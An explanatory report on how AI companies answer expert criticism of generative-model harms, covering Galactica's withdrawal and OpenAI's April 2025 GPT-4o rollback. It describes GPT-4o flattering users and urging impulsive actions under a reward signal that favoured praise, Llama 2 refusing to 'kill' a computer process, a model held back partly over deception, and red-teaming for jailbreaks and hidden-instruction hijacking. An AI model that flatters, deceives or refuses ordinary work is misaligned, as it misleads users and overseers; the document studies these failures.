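# How AI developers respond to expert criticism of harms from generative models

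## The people involved and the replies open to a company

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best-known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. When a user types a question, the model builds an answer piece by piece. Each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far, based on the enormous body of text OpenAI used to train the model. A likely answer can still be false or dangerous. Since 2022, scientists, doctors, auditors and campaigners have repeatedly told the companies behind such models that the output hurts people. The companies' responses have ranged from flat denial to withdrawing the product.

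The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, distinguishes two kinds of company involved in these disputes: developers, which produce all or part of a system, and deployers, which are responsible for it once people are using it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used this distinction to sort the database's 962 incidents. Often one company is both developer and deployer, but when the roles are split between two companies, each can blame the other.

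### How a model reaches the public

The form in which people get hold of a model largely settles what its developer can later undo.

A company can easily withdraw a model that it offers only through a demo page, a website where anyone can try it. The developer runs everything on its own computers, and few outsiders have had time to build on the model, so taking the page down causes the company little harm beyond embarrassment. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with advanced models, cites both cases and warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it.

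Paying customers depend on the developer's model, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. Because the developer still holds the model, it can filter the output, cut off a customer or stop the service. But a sudden stop breaks customers' applications, and *Deployment Corrections* warns that in some industries this could lead to deaths or large financial losses.

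A model may also sit inside another company's product, where the user may not know whose model it is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built a common form for reporting problems with AI systems in *FLARE-AI*, give the example of Anthropic's Claude. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or an outside product such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a problem, the developer needs to know the model, the version, the channel and, because local laws differ, the user's location. In most of the reporting systems the researchers surveyed, users are asked only for the model's name or have to put the rest in an open text box.

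A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it. The developer can delete the original download page, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

### Who counts as an expert critic

Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every serious problem themselves, especially when people use a system in settings its developers never considered. Outsiders bring knowledge of the subject, new ways of testing, and independence, so "expert" has to include people without computer science degrees.

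Scientists can tell when a fluent answer in their field is wrong. A chemist can spot an error in a model's paragraph on solvents without access to the model's workings. Auditors test more systematically, for instance by asking one question in hundreds of variations and counting the failures, while security researchers look for ways around a system's safeguards. Clinicians see the effects on patients. The AI Incident Database includes a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. That advice would pass unnoticed on most websites, and it takes someone who has treated or lived with an eating disorder to see immediately why it is dangerous on such a helpline. This is a reason to count people with direct experience of a harm as experts in it.

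Civil society groups tend to work by publicity. Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, trace how the American Civil Liberties Union revealed in May 2018 that Amazon was marketing its facial recognition service, Rekognition, to Washington County for identifying suspects. A petition with 150,000 signatures followed, and so did a protest by Amazon's own employees. (Facial recognition is an older technology than generative models, but the companies and the quarrels are much the same.)

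Developers have staff or contractors do red teaming, which means trying to find a system's weak points by deliberately making it fail or cause harm. These testers see a model before its release, but the developer decides what to do about their findings and how much to publish.

Critics can still be wrong. A scientist may judge a model on only a few questions, a campaign group has reason to pick the worst cases, and a security researcher may demonstrate an attack that no ordinary user would attempt. Developers raise all of these objections, sometimes fairly.

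The people harmed are often not users. Richards and colleagues sorted them into overlapping groups that include job applicants assessed by an employer's AI system, passers-by in the street, and well-known people impersonated in deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). These people never accepted the product's terms and may have no account through which to complain, so someone else usually has to take their case to the company.

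### Flaw, incident, harm and misuse

Much of the argument between companies and critics depends on four words, and an invented example can show how they differ. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that tells parents how much of a common painkiller to give a child. When a parent types the child's weight in pounds, the chatbot sometimes reads it as kilograms. A 40-pound child, who weighs about 18 kilograms, then gets the dose for a 40-kilogram child, which is more than twice the right amount.

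This is a flaw from the day of release, before any parent has asked a question. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, the company need not have written down a rule against overdosing children. Safety engineers would call this a hazard and security specialists would call it a vulnerability. Both terms mean conditions that may lead to an incident.

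A father follows the advice and measures out the dose. This is an incident even if the mother reads the packet and stops him in time, because the AI Incident Database counts any event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The harm is the injury, which in this case would be the child falling ill after swallowing the medicine. The database does not define harm strictly, and contributors need only give a plausible argument that some occurred, so an entry records an allegation, not a finding of fault.

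The company replies that its terms describe the chatbot as "general information only", and that the father misused it. Misuse is use of a system against its stated purpose or rules. If a different user had entered a false weight to get a poisonous dose, nearly everyone would call that misuse. But the father asked a dosing chatbot about a dose, and it is hard to see what else the product was for. If the chatbot will help a poisoner who tells a simple lie, a critic can report that as a flaw too, since under the definition above a flaw may exist whether or not anyone acts with malice.

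### What a company can say

The usual way to classify such replies comes from crisis communication, the study of how organisations speak when something has gone wrong. In *Crisis Management and Communications*, Coombs lists 13 replies from the least to the most accommodating. The more accommodating a reply is, the further it puts the victims' needs before the organisation's own. His Situational Crisis Communication Theory groups the main replies into three classes: deny, diminish and rebuild. For the painkiller chatbot, replies from each class might sound like this.

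| Class | Reply | What the company might say |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Attack the accuser | The pharmacist who complained works for a rival. |
| Deny | Denial | Our chatbot gives correct doses. |
| Deny | Scapegoat | Parents are typing in the wrong weight. |
| Diminish | Excuse | Nobody could have foreseen a mix-up of units. |
| Diminish | Justification | The extra dose was too small to injure a child. |
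| Rebuild | Compensation | We will pay the family's medical bills. |
| Rebuild | Apology | This was our fault, and we ask the family to forgive us. |

Four of the other six entries are narrower excuses, such as claiming good intentions. The other two are supplements, in which the organisation praises people for how they have behaved or reminds them of its past good works.

The theory also covers when to use each reply. It assumes, from observation, that people look for someone to blame when something bad happens suddenly, and that those who blame the organisation get angry, buy less and speak ill of it. A manager should therefore first ask what type of crisis the public sees. If an outsider tampered with the product, people see the organisation as a victim and hold it barely responsible. They see a technical error as an accident and assign the organisation low responsibility. They see human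 error or deliberate misconduct as preventable and assign it high responsibility. The manager should then check for similar past crises or a bad reputation, since either makes the threat worse. The greater the threat, the more accommodating the reply should be.

A warning before release can change the type of crisis an AI company faces. If a pharmacist had told the company about the pounds and it launched anyway, the overdose would start to look like misconduct. Criticism that arrives before anyone is hurt is what the theory calls a challenge, a claim that the organisation is behaving improperly. The theory's guidelines recommend denying challenges wherever a company can sustain the denial. A communications department that follows them may therefore deny the early reports that would have been most useful to the engineers.

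That is a limit of the theory, which is about protecting reputations, though Coombs puts public safety before reputation. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) go further in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, where they sort the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents under their own scheme, with his theory as part of its background. They treat denial as friction in a safety system because it delays the information that regulators, courts and the public need before they can act, and so may prolong exposure to the harm. It is also unclear how long the threat to reputation lasts for a very large company. Wen and Holweg compared share prices and news sentiment before and after the outcry over facial recognition at Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and could isolate only short-term swings. Four companies are a small sample, but the result gives little reason to think that public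 anger alone forces a change.

With AI, scapegoating can take the form of attributing a failure to the public's misuse of the technology. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and noticed companies taking advantage of the uncertainty about who is accountable when an AI system goes wrong. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) use the name "mirroring" for blaming misuse, and class it as denial. They tested it on 586 Americans, who each read a news story that blamed a fictitious airline's chatbot failure on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Participants then read the airline's response, which always blamed the customers. When the response expressed no sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 on a seven-point scale if the news story had also blamed customers, and 3.46 if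 it had blamed someone else. When the response did express sympathy, both averages were about 4.3. No group read an admission of fault, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting fault would have worked better.

The timing of a company's response may matter more than its wording. Coombs reports consistent findings that a crisis does less damage to an organisation that discloses it first. In one study Coombs describes, the type of reply made no difference to reputation after such a disclosure.

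### What a company can do

Apart from what it says, a company can fix the system, restrict it or withdraw it.

Fixing a flaw means changing the system so that the flaw goes away. In the painkiller case, the chatbot could ask every parent which unit they mean. Repairs to a general-purpose model are less complete. One common method trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers, but *Deployment Corrections* notes that this steers a model away from dangerous output without removing its ability to produce it. A filter that blocks bad answers before users see them doesn't change the model itself.

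The same framework lists several kinds of restriction: bans on individual users, access for approved customers only, caps on the number of requests, limits on particular features, and prohibitions on high-stakes uses. A developer can combine them, for example by capping requests for everyone except an emergency service that relies on the model. Popchanovska and colleagues distinguish limits on what the system can do from limits on where or for what purpose people may use it, such as closing a service in a single country.

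A developer can withdraw a system, version or feature temporarily or permanently. It may restore the previous version, which engineers call a rollback, or may have to withdraw earlier versions too if they share the fault. The most drastic options are to delete the model or promise not to bring it back until an independent reviewer agrees. Nearly all of these measures work only if the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the weights are open, the measures apply only to any part of the service the developer still hosts.

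A company can also do nothing. Popchanovska and colleagues count silence, long delay and concealment of a known harm as avoidance, and place them alongside denial. The AI Incident Database records an official response only if the company publicly acknowledges the incident, so it records none when a company stays silent.

Real replies mix these elements. Wen and Holweg found that the four companies each responded differently to very similar criticism. Amazon deflected the criticism by arguing that everything depended on how customers used the technology, and it blamed misuse for the bias that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found. IBM focused on improvement. It introduced software to detect bias and a more varied set of faces, and it tightened access to one of its tools. Microsoft sought validation by inviting an outside party to audit its ethics and by turning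 to governments, a response that does not clearly fit under deny, diminish or rebuild. Wen and Holweg call Google's response pre-emption.

A company can also act on a criticism while denying that it did anything wrong. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy but said it believed it complied with European data protection law. It then remedied several of the violations the authority had identified and reopened the service that spring, while the investigation continued. Popchanovska and colleagues record both a restriction and a denial here, which seems right. A company has reason to act without conceding anything, since Coombs points out that lawyers may try to use even an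 expression of concern as an admission of guilt. It is harder for outsiders to tell when a company apologises and promises a repair but doesn't make it, because a news report of the promise does not establish that anyone carried it out.

A full case has six stages. Testers or outside scientists give a warning, the company releases the model, people outside the company report harm, the company replies, and it then adds a restriction, either by choice or on a regulator's order. The sixth stage is the result, which may be a lasting fix, the quiet return of the same feature, or copies that nobody can recall. Many cases skip a stage, and some end with the company's reply.

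## Meta's Galactica, withdrawn after three days

Galactica went through almost all of those stages in three days. Meta opened a public demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Scientists posted its mistakes within hours, and Meta had taken the demo down by Thursday morning. Meta's chief AI scientist complained that people had been misusing it. Several of the people responsible have since given explanations of the launch that don't entirely match what Meta said that week.

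### What Meta built and what it promised

Galactica came from a team of about eight people at Papers with Code, a website Meta bought in 2019 that helps researchers find the code behind machine-learning papers. The team was worried about information overload. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues noted in *Galactica* (2022), the paper that accompanied the demo, that researchers posted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv in May 2022. A search engine can find those papers, but people still have to read them and write the review articles or encyclopedia entries, so the team wanted a model that would do the writing as well.

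Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. About 83% came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and databases of molecules and proteins. Other developers mostly used whatever they could collect from the web, but Galactica's team chose its sources, expecting this to produce a better model.

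The team put markers around every citation in Galactica's training text, so that the model learned to produce a reference wherever a scientific author would give one. The model generated the title and the author's name from learned patterns, as it did all its text, without looking them up, so it could credit a real scientist with a paper that did not exist. Taylor and colleagues knew of this weakness, which the field calls hallucination. They measured how often the largest version of the model named the right paper, and compared its accuracy with that of search tools.

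| What the model had to cite | Items | Galactica correct | Best search tool correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| The reference an author gave at a particular point in a paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

The team took these results as a sign that language models could overtake search, and Galactica clearly did better on these tests. Some of the misses in the last row may even have been sensible alternatives to the author's choice. But when a search tool misses, it still returns a real paper, while Galactica could return one that didn't exist.

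Galactica also scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. Two large general models scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues called the absolute performance low. They listed verification, a way to ensure that the output is correct, as future work critical for any production use.

The publicity was much bolder. Meta advertised a model that could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate proteins. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, tweeted that Galactica would take typed text and "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". But Meta also warned visitors to the demo site to check what they read, because the text could look authentic and confident and still be wrong. Meta had therefore disclosed the main flaw before anyone complained about it, on the same site where it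 invited people to rely on the model.

### What people got from it

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, posted a series of examples of Galactica's output. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote, in a thread that Vice reported. Some generated articles credited real researchers with nonexistent papers or linked to nonexistent code. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked for an encyclopedia entry about himself and judged 85% of it false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

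Other people deliberately tried to get bad output from Galactica. It wrote a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass, an article on the benefits of antisemitism and a history of bears in space. When asked about linguistic prejudice, it wrote that Black people have no language of their own, one of several examples in Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled*.

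Meta's filter on the demo drew a separate complaint. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. The filter would have blocked a doctor's search for AIDS research, even though it allowed the crushed-glass study.

These examples don't show how bad the model was overall, because people share the funniest and most shocking results, and nobody drew a fair sample of questions and counted the errors. Taylor and colleagues did measure bias systematically. Given 1,508 pairs of sentences, Galactica favored the more stereotyped one 60.5% of the time, against 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (an ideal score is 50%). Galactica did better than its rivals, but choosing between two ready-made sentences reveals little about what a model will write when someone requests an essay in praise of bigotry.

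The more damaging evidence came from ordinary questions. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) describe asking Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own research fields. It used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms. They concluded that a tool is no use for explaining things if only an expert can check its explanations. That seems right for students and people outside the field, though an expert might still want a quick draft.

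The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content*. The entry names Meta as both developer and deployer. It lists the harmed parties as Meta, Facebook and minority groups, but not the scientists whose names appeared on papers they didn't write.

### The quarrel

Besides the individual errors, Black objected that Galactica's text would get into real submissions because it was grammatical and felt real. He expected reviewers to struggle to detect it, other authors to copy its false references into their own papers, and researchers to be credited with work they had never done. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a warning about hallucination would do nothing to prevent it. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the whole approach, arguing that a language model has information only about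 how words are distributed in its training text, not about what is true.

LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo and a convenience, comparable to driver assistance in a car, with the human author still in control. The comparison is fair when a scientist lets the model suggest a sentence and then corrects it, but it works less well for references. A driver can see when the car is leaving its lane, whereas an invented citation looks exactly like a real one until somebody tries to find the paper. Two days earlier, LeCun had also advertised Galactica as writing the paper with "everything" in it, which goes well beyond assisting an author.

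When the demo closed, LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In Coombs's scheme this is scapegoating, a form of denial. A spokesperson diminished the problem by calling Galactica a research experiment and "not a source of truth". In its official statement, Meta thanked the community for its feedback, said it had paused the demo, and blamed nobody.

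The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022) that Meta, not its critics, had decided to close the demo. LeCun replied in the comments that Galactica was really a kind of predictive keyboard, and that complaining about the crushed-glass article was like wanting to ban kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He added that most of the critics had never tried the model, and that some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions. Gelman could not see the difference between abusing a model and finding its weaknesses, which LeCun had just said was a purpose of the demo. LeCun has the stronger case about the accusations, but Gelman is surely right that prompts like the crushed-glass one help find a model's weaknesses.

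In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng (2022), a prominent AI researcher and teacher, praised the research and asked for less vitriol towards the researchers. But he wished Meta had assessed benefits and harms more thoroughly before releasing the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. He also thought distrust of Meta explained part of the reaction. Stability AI, a much less familiar company, had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Ng did not find this unfair, since a company's record matters and a large company can push a product on far more people. Coombs's theory would also predict a harsher reaction to Meta, because past crises make a new one worse. That August, Meta had released BlenderBot, a chatbot that made offensive and untrue statements.

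### Why the demo came down

LeCun wrote in the comments on Gelman's blog that the team itself had decided to withdraw Galactica because the reaction distressed them so much. He said that neither public relations nor the management of Meta's AI research lab had any part in the decision.

Thomas Scialom, a Galactica co-author, gave a similar account ten months later on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023). He said the team removed the demo "because of all the noise". He conceded that the webpage had overclaimed by saying the model could write a paper. He thought it was also a mistake to present Galactica as able to answer questions when the team had not yet trained it to follow instructions.

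Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta withdrew the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She admitted that the company had probably misjudged what people would expect, and that it had released the model without a guide to responsible use. She also remembered the release as "low-key", which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet.

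Ross Taylor, the lead author, gave the frankest account in a post that Willison (2023) reproduces. He wrote that the team was overstretched and released a base model "without checks". They had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload. They released the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, which would help with later training. Journalists asked about other things instead, and Taylor conceded that "we should have known better".

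In a later interview, Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor said the team had raised the demo's temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses a less likely next word. He said they did this to improve the prose, but it made the citations worse. If he is right, visitors saw more invented references than the published accuracy figures would suggest.

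Taylor still thought the criticism was overblown. When asked about the withdrawal, he said the true reasons would astonish people and that he wasn't sure he could discuss them. So it remains unclear why Meta withdrew Galactica. Everyone agrees that the withdrawal followed the outcry, but only Pineau mentions protecting users, and none of them describes a flaw the team discovered after launch.

The withdrawal was also partial, because the weights stayed available to download. Gelman wondered what it meant to pause a demo while still distributing the model. Pausing it mostly cut off people who were curious, and anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still do so without the demo's filter or on-screen warnings.

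Meta handled its next model differently. When it released Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it, and LeCun said the reason was the "vitriol" over Galactica. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. For Llama 2, released that July, Meta red-teamed extensively and held back one of the four sizes it had trained, mainly because it did worse on safety. Scialom reported that users then complained the model was too safe. For example, it refused to "kill" a computer process.

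### Birhane and Raji's charge

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the AI researchers Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji argued in a WIRED essay, *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, that excitement about what language models could do was distracting people from the harm the models were already causing. One of their examples was Google's search engine, which used a language model called BERT. When someone searched for how to handle a seizure, Google returned advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, both of which doctors warn against. Researchers had shown years earlier that such models handled the word "not" badly, so Birhane and Raji considered this a foreseeable result of Google's choices.

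Their first claim is about credit and blame. They wrote that a model's builders and admirers present it as an autonomous marvel when it does well, but that the builders point to society, or to data that supposedly just occurs naturally, when it does badly. Both accounts leave out the engineers' decisions. The tweets by LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, fit this claim. On Tuesday he said Galactica would write the paper, and by Thursday he said users were misusing it. The research paper doesn't fit, because Taylor and colleagues took credit for selecting the data themselves and said that their model's scores for truthfulness were still low. Taylor and Scialom later named particular engineering decisions that had gone wrong. The claim is therefore true of LeCun's public defense of Galactica, but much less true of the people who built it.

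The essay's second claim is that companies recast criticism as an attack. Birhane and Raji quoted the "casually misusing it" tweet and LeCun's apparent agreement that this was "why we can't have nice things". The message he had endorsed also said that critics "abused the model and misrepresented it". This evidence supports their claim, but Meta's official statement did the opposite. Ng, who was not an apologist for the release, also saw vitriol directed at the researchers. Some of what LeCun called an attack was one, but he was wrong to use the same word for people typing awkward questions into a public demo.

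Finally, Birhane and Raji thought it essential that a wide range of people probe these models, but they objected to companies leaving the work to unpaid outsiders after release. They argued that the developers should have done it beforehand. They added that much of the important checking falls to scholars of colour, many of them Black women, and to junior researchers in insecure jobs.

Taylor's own account is stronger evidence about unpaid work than anything in the essay. He told Lambert that the demo was a way to collect "lots of prompts and information quickly" and catch up with larger rivals. The public was supplying Meta with research material, whether or not people knew it. The Galactica case offers less support for the essay's point about who checks the models. The critics quoted by reporters were mostly well established, among them a Max Planck director and several professors, but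 this may only reflect whom reporters call. Birhane and Raji were describing the whole field over many years, and one three-day episode can neither confirm nor refute their description.

### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also produced fluent but false text, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement. In one early answer, it said that crushed porcelain in breast milk could help a baby's digestion. Within two months, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

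While people were still arguing about Galactica, The Decoder predicted that stopping it would not solve the problem, because researchers would turn to general models that might be even less accurate. Researchers did turn to general models almost at once. On accuracy, Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, and Scialom still defended its citations.

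Black was right that invented references would get past people whose job was to check them. By September 2023, ChatGPT was notorious for plausible citations to things that did not exist, and lawyers had presented a judge with cases that never happened, as Jon Krohn, host of the Super Data Science Podcast, recalled when he interviewed Scialom. Black was also right that a warning would not be enough, since OpenAI had published one. But his central fear was about science, and the court case is only indirect evidence for it. Testing it properly would require counting the untraceable references in papers published before and after 2022, then checking how many later authors had copied them.

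Marcus made the bolder prediction that Galactica would be the tipping point for a gigantic increase in misinformation unless somebody stopped it. This looks wrong about Galactica specifically. Although Meta never recalled the weights, it was ChatGPT that put invented citations in front of a mass public.

LeCun argued that the critics greatly overestimated the risk, and that people had worried about the misuse of language models for years without much of it happening. The Decoder agreed that no flood of fake news had yet appeared, even though comparable models were free to download. This was a reasonable argument in November 2022, but the evidence came from a period when few people outside the field had used a language model. The argument also overlooked harm caused without malicious intent, as in the case of the lawyers, who appear to have simply believed what the chatbot told them.

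## Expert warnings before release

Ross Taylor conceded that his team released Galactica without checks. By 2025 OpenAI had many checks, but its experts could still struggle to get the company to act on what they noticed. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled testers who had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. In January 2026 its advisers opposed a plan for erotic conversations, but the company kept the plan for about two more months. In September 2026, however, its own researchers objected to a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI held it back.

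### Who can object, and who can stop a launch

Red teamers attack nearly finished models. Many of them look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report published with a major model in September 2026, describes how staff and outsiders hunt for jailbreaks, OpenAI fixes weaknesses they find, and engineers later rerun old attacks to make sure the model still resists them.

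Software now carries out much of the adversarial testing. In one set of tests, other AI models wrote the hostile prompts, and half of them came from a model whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training. This reduces the chance that a good score only reflects practice on familiar attacks. In a harder test, the attacker reads each answer and tries again, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of a hundred independent attempts only about 37% of the time.

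OpenAI also worked with outside organisations, though it still decides whether to launch. The company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or document could hijack the model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the model's alignment, meaning how far it does what its developers and users intend.

Experienced model designers at OpenAI talk to each new version before launch in what staff call "vibe checks", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and look for answers that seem wrong even when test scores are fine. In April 2025, their opinions were only advisory. Formal safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination,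 mainly to track its progress.

A formal limit has more force, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. It responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The limit slowed the launch, but the company released the model on 3 September after confirming that it had reached the critical level and adding protections.

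Advisory councils can be consulted earlier, when a feature may be only a plan. OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The members include a former pediatrician and researchers who study how technology affects mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular meetings and wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," so the council has no veto. It can still influence details. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some future members about parental controls, and they helped decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress.

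### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, engineers train a base model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several scoring systems, called reward signals, rate them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight given to each signal shapes the model's character.

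In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented numbers shows how such a signal can reward flattery. Suppose a user wants to spend her savings on opening a café in a village that already has three. An honest answer that points out the competition scores 0.8 on the main signal, and a flattering one that calls the plan brave scores 0.5. On the thumbs signal they score 0.4 and 0.9, because people enjoy praise. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer scores higher on the main signal.

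Besides the thumbs signal, OpenAI's update included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

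OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which could be dangerous for someone in poor mental health.

The automated test results looked good because the tests used to approve launches covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance but had not yet made their work part of the launch process. The trial on a small number of users also looked good, but it had a worse flaw. OpenAI judged it by thumbs ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by how they used the model. It had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the trial was likely to repeat the mistake made in training. People also tend to rate advice before they find out what happens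 if they follow it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style, but no one explicitly warned about sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against encouraging results from tests and users, and decided to launch.

OpenAI later called its decision to set aside testers' doubts about the update "the wrong call". The company had these people test its models to catch problems that its metrics didn't, so good results on those metrics were a poor reason to dismiss their doubts. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since testers presumably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. It would help to know how often that happens.

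About a week earlier, outside critics had given a broader warning after OpenAI downgraded persuasion in the framework it uses to track severe risks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "downgrading deception strikes me as a mistake". Another critic said that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and people who know little about AI. They were right that a model's influence on its users needed more attention. But OpenAI probably would not have caught the GPT-4o problem by keeping persuasion in the framework, because the framework covers catastrophic abilities and the update changed the model's personality.

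OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. LeCun had blamed Galactica's users for misusing it, whereas OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for correctly interpreting users' thumbs-up feedback.

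### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

Along with the apology, OpenAI published a list of changes it would make. Later safety reports can be used to partly check whether it made them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health that October, after OpenAI worked with clinicians. The GPT-6 Astra card has further tests of this kind, and so does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

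| Promise of May 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception. Whether it would block a model for flattery is less clear. |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Unclear. The GPT-6 Astra card has tests for deception, mental health and teenagers' emotional reliance, but no heading for sycophancy among its behaviour tests. |
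| Offer some models to volunteers in an "alpha" phase | Unclear. GPT-6 Astra had a period of restricted use, but inside OpenAI. |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Hard to check from outside, because safety reports mostly contain scores. |
| Improve automated tests and user trials | The tests have clearly expanded. The user trials are harder to judge. |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI now tests its rules for under-18s in six areas, including emotional reliance. |
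| Announce even small updates and explain known limitations | GPT-6.1 Terra got its own safety report. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI disclosed that the model had become harder to monitor. |

The missing heading for sycophancy is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since it could test for sycophancy without giving the test its own section. But the omission makes the promise hard to verify, and sycophancy was the fault that caused the episode. The tests of emotional reliance only partly replace a sycophancy test, because a model that discourages a lonely teenager from depending on it can still tell an adult that a terrible business plan is brilliant.

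### Adult mode

On the day OpenAI introduced its well-being council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff. He argued that the company should "treat adult users like adults" and that it was not the world's "elected moral police". He also suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in early 2026 and limit its erotic content to text.

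In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its planned adult mode, and all the members reportedly opposed it. (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the number of members as eight, but OpenAI's page about the council lists six.) The members expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and thought minors would certainly gain access. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

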